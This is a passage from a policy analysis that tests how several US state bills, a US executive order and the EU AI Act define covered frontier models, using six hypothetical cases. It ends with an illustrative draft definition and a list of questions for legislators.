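| D | Language model distilled from A | 4×10^24 | Another company | $4 million at most |
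| E | A's weights, fine-tuned | 4×10^25, on top of A's | Another company | $12 million |
| F | Model of biological sequences | 5×10^23 | University laboratory | $500,000 |

The costs matter because SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act of 2025 both had cost conditions. Every cost except E's assumes a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, Foley & Lardner's estimate from 2024. E's $12 million works out at 30 cents per 10^18 operations, so its developer must have bought computing after the price had fallen.

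The results also rest on the assumptions that the developers of A, B and C each spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, that those of D and E spend less, and that none of the six developers has trained any other large model. The tests use SB 1047's original numbers and treat AB 1 as changing SB 53's wording only where the summary by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan or the commentary by Mowshowitz describes a change.

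| Case | Executive Order 14110, placeholder | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | EU AI Act, Article 51 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Full duties | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted | Full duties |
| B | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless rebutted | Full duties |
| C | Yes | Yes | Light duties | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted | Full duties |
| D | No | No | No | No | No, unless the Commission designates it | No |
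| E | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Depends on what the company knows about A | Light duties |
| F | Yes | No | No | No | Probably not | No |

F is the simplest disagreement. Only the executive order had a separate threshold for biology, and Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models.

### Case B: the best model is too small

Four of the texts leave out the most capable model on the market because they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of capability. Anthropic's disclosure shows that case B is realistic. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now wants to lower the threshold that determines which companies must write safety plans and report incidents.

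AB 1 and the EU AI Act both cover B, but AB 1 does so only because its compute threshold is lower. If a developer later matched B's capabilities using 8×10^24 operations, AB 1 would not cover the new model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act still could, because its underlying test is "high impact capabilities".

### Case D: a copy of the ability, but not of the weights

None of the six texts automatically covers D, although D may have much of A's ability. SB 53 counts the training of a "preceding foundation model" only when a developer modifies that model, and D has new weights. In AGORA's text of SB 1047, a derivative has to be a *copy* of a covered model. The bill required A's developer to plan for the possibility of someone using A to "create another covered model", but D is too small to be one.

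New York's original text had a distillation clause with a $5 million minimum, which D doesn't reach. At 30 cents per 10^18 operations, a student model trained with four times D's compute would also have been below the minimum.

The EU can reach D in two ways. The Commission can designate it, and the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate A's outputs, unless those outputs are public. Counting that compute would bring D's total to 10^25 operations if generating the outputs took another 6×10^24. If A uses 500 billion parameters for each token, that is enough compute to generate about 6 trillion tokens. A student model with 30 billion parameters could train on about 22 trillion tokens with 4×10^24 operations, so a distillation project of this size is possible.

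### Case E: two companies, one model

Training Model E took 2.6×10^26 operations in total, but the company that fine-tuned it performed only 4×10^25 of them. The executive order's interim threshold covered any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without specifying whose training counted.

SB 53 is clearer about whether E is a frontier model than about which company must report its incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act's compute count as including the initial training and later fine-tuning, which makes E a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, and E's company probably hasn't. A's developer is certainly a frontier developer, but under AGORA's text of the Act it has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and it could argue that E belongs to somebody else. If E's company successfully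 argued that it isn't a frontier developer, and A's developer that E isn't its model, nobody would have to report an incident involving E.

The company meets AB 1's threshold of 10^25 operations on either reading, but only because its own 4×10^25 operations are enough. It would be unclear whether a company that fine-tuned A with 8×10^24 operations met the threshold.

The answer is clearest under SB 1047, where E is a covered model because it exceeds both parts of the bill's fine-tuning threshold, 3×10^25 operations and $10 million. But if the price of computing fell by another sixth, from 30 cents to 25, the same work would cost $10 million and E would no longer be covered. It wouldn't be a fine-tuned derivative either, because that category included only models fine-tuned with at most 3×10^25 operations. The two categories were evidently meant to meet, but they left a gap for large, cheap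 modifications. They also overlapped, since a model fine-tuned with exactly 3×10^25 operations at a cost of $11 million was in both.

Under the EU's one-third rule, the limit for changes to A is 7.3×10^25 operations if E's company knows or can estimate A's total training compute, and the company is well below that. Otherwise the limit is about 3.3×10^24, which the company exceeds twelvefold. Anyone who downloads A can count its parameters but can't tell from the weights how many tokens its developer trained it on.

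The RAISE Act of 2025 did not cover E's company, because a developer had to have spent more than $100 million training frontier models to count as a large developer.

### How far the answers depend on price, and what "yes" requires

If A and C had also cost 30 cents per 10^18 operations, their prices would have been $66 million and $90 million, and neither SB 1047 nor the 2025 RAISE Act would have covered either model. SB 1047 would not have covered E either, because its fine-tuning clause applied only to versions of a covered model. One change in price reverses five of the 36 answers in the table, without any change in what the models can do.

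The texts also ask very different things of the companies they cover. Under SB 1047, C's developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before it started training. Later it would have needed a yearly independent audit and a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior executive. For the same release, SB 53 requires a web page with seven items:

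- the developer's website;
- a way to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on use.

An ordinary model card satisfies this requirement if it contains the same information. SB 53's other light duties are also manageable for a start-up.

AB 1 would place a state evaluator inside C's developer. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would also lower the level of harm in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. A drafter who widens coverage and lowers the harm level in the same bill should test each change separately on the cases to see which creates the burden.

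### An illustrative definition

The seven clauses below are an illustration, not a recommended bill. They assume a state that already has SB 53's definitions of a foundation model and an affiliate, its two levels of duty, and an agency able to judge test results.

> (1) "Training compute" means all arithmetic operations, in any number format, that anyone performed to produce a model's final weights, each counted once. It includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating data to train the model, even if the developer discarded the data. It does not include training another model whose outputs the developer used.

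This makes E's total 2.6×10^26 and removes any argument about which stages count. It leaves out abandoned runs unless their weights went into the final model. However, a company that builds on someone else's model needs that developer's compute figures. The count still doesn't reflect most of the ability that D gained by distilling A, so distillation needs its own rule.

> (2) "Frontier model" means a foundation model that (a) has training compute above 10^25 operations, or is in training and will exceed that number under its developer's plans; or (b) was trained on outputs that its developer deliberately obtained from a model described in (a) for that purpose. It also means any AI model that the agency designates under clause (6).

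At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, training a model with B's abilities would take more than 10^25 operations for about two years, but more than 3×10^25 for only 11 months. The EU also uses the lower threshold, so companies that sell there already have to track it. However, it covers dozens of ordinary models. Part (b) is broad too, because it covers a model even if such outputs were a small part of its training data. If they had to be the main part, developers could easily avoid the definition by adding other text.

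> (3) "Frontier developer" means a person that, together with its affiliates, has contributed more than 3×10^24 operations to a model that was a frontier model when that work ended, or has begun work intending to do so. For a designated model, it means the person named in the designation.

The minimum excludes a student who fine-tunes A on one chip, while D and E both exceed it. Without the words "when that work ended", A's developer would also be responsible for E, since it contributed most of E's operations. A company that adds 2×10^24 operations to someone else's model is still not covered, even if its work takes the total past 10^25.

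> (4) "Large frontier developer" means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year.

Either condition is enough. The clause counts all AI research, so a company can't stay below the limit by moving experiments to smaller models. C's developer keeps the light duties until it spends $1 billion in a year, even though its model is larger than A.

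> (5) "Biological model" means an AI model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences or molecular structures. Its developer must notify the agency before releasing it.

The threshold for biological models comes from the executive order and is the weakest in the draft. Biological models have grown quickly since 2023, so it may now cover a good deal of routine academic work. That is tolerable only because the sole duty is to file a short notice. A general model that learned a lot of biology from a mixed dataset is still covered only by clause (2), if at all.

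> (6) The agency may designate an AI model that could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk, and may release a model from the duties of large developers if tests rule out such a contribution. It may by rule change the numbers and measures in clauses (1) to (5) for the same purpose. Until it does, those clauses apply as written.

Under this draft, only designation can cover a dangerous model that used very little compute, and it may come after the model is public. Officials can release some of the models that the low threshold covers unnecessarily from the definition, but developers have to wait for a decision. Both powers give officials discretion that a governor could misuse.

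> (7) A person must send the agency its estimate of training compute and the method behind it within 14 days of knowing that it is a frontier developer, or would be one if the estimate were 30 percent higher.

The duty to send an estimate lets someone other than the developer check whether the law applies. For a new model trained from scratch without distillation, the duty starts at about 7.7×10^24 operations, so some companies will have to file paperwork about models that the law doesn't otherwise cover. A company that conceals its training will still be hard to find.

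The six cases now come out as follows:

| Case | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full duties | 2.2×10^26 operations and $3 billion revenue |
| B | Full duties | 8×10^25 is above 10^25, and revenue is $20 billion |
| C | Light duties | Revenue is too low, and so is spending unless it exceeds $1 billion |
| D | Light duties | Deliberate distillation from A, with more than 3×10^24 operations |
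| E | Light duties for the second company | The total is above 10^25, and its own share is above 3×10^24 |
| F | Notice only | Biological data and more than 10^23 operations |

The result for D is the least secure. A company could make a weaker student model with 2×10^24 operations, half of D's total, and have no duties until the agency noticed the model. The company could also deny having used A's outputs, which would be hard to disprove without its training records.

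The draft was written to cover these six models, so the table can't show whether it covers too much. To test that, a drafter needs cases that the law should arguably leave alone, such as a software company with $600 million in revenue and one unremarkable model at 2×10^25. Under this draft, the company has the full duties until the agency exempts the model. If legislators find that unacceptable, they can raise the compute threshold for large developers' duties to 5×10^25. That would still cover B, but as training becomes more efficient, models with B's abilities would fall below the threshold sooner.

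### Questions to put to any draft

Three of these questions, on early notice, simplicity and outside checking, follow criteria that SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology for reviewing the law's definitions.

- Does the draft count total operations, and what happens to a model exactly on the line?
- Which stages of training count, and does it matter who carried them out?
- Does it cover the most capable model on the market today, and would it still do so if a developer built that model with a quarter of the compute?
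- If one company trains a model and another changes it, who has to report an incident?
- Can a company distil a covered model and stay outside the law?
- Which answers change if the price of computing falls by two thirds?
- Can a developer tell before training starts whether it will have duties?
- How many separate facts does it need to work that out?
- Can anyone else check the answer?
- Which other terms in the bill, such as "critical safety incident", depend on this definition?
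- Who can change it, in which direction, and what applies until they do?
- Which harmless model does it cover, and what would its developer have to do?
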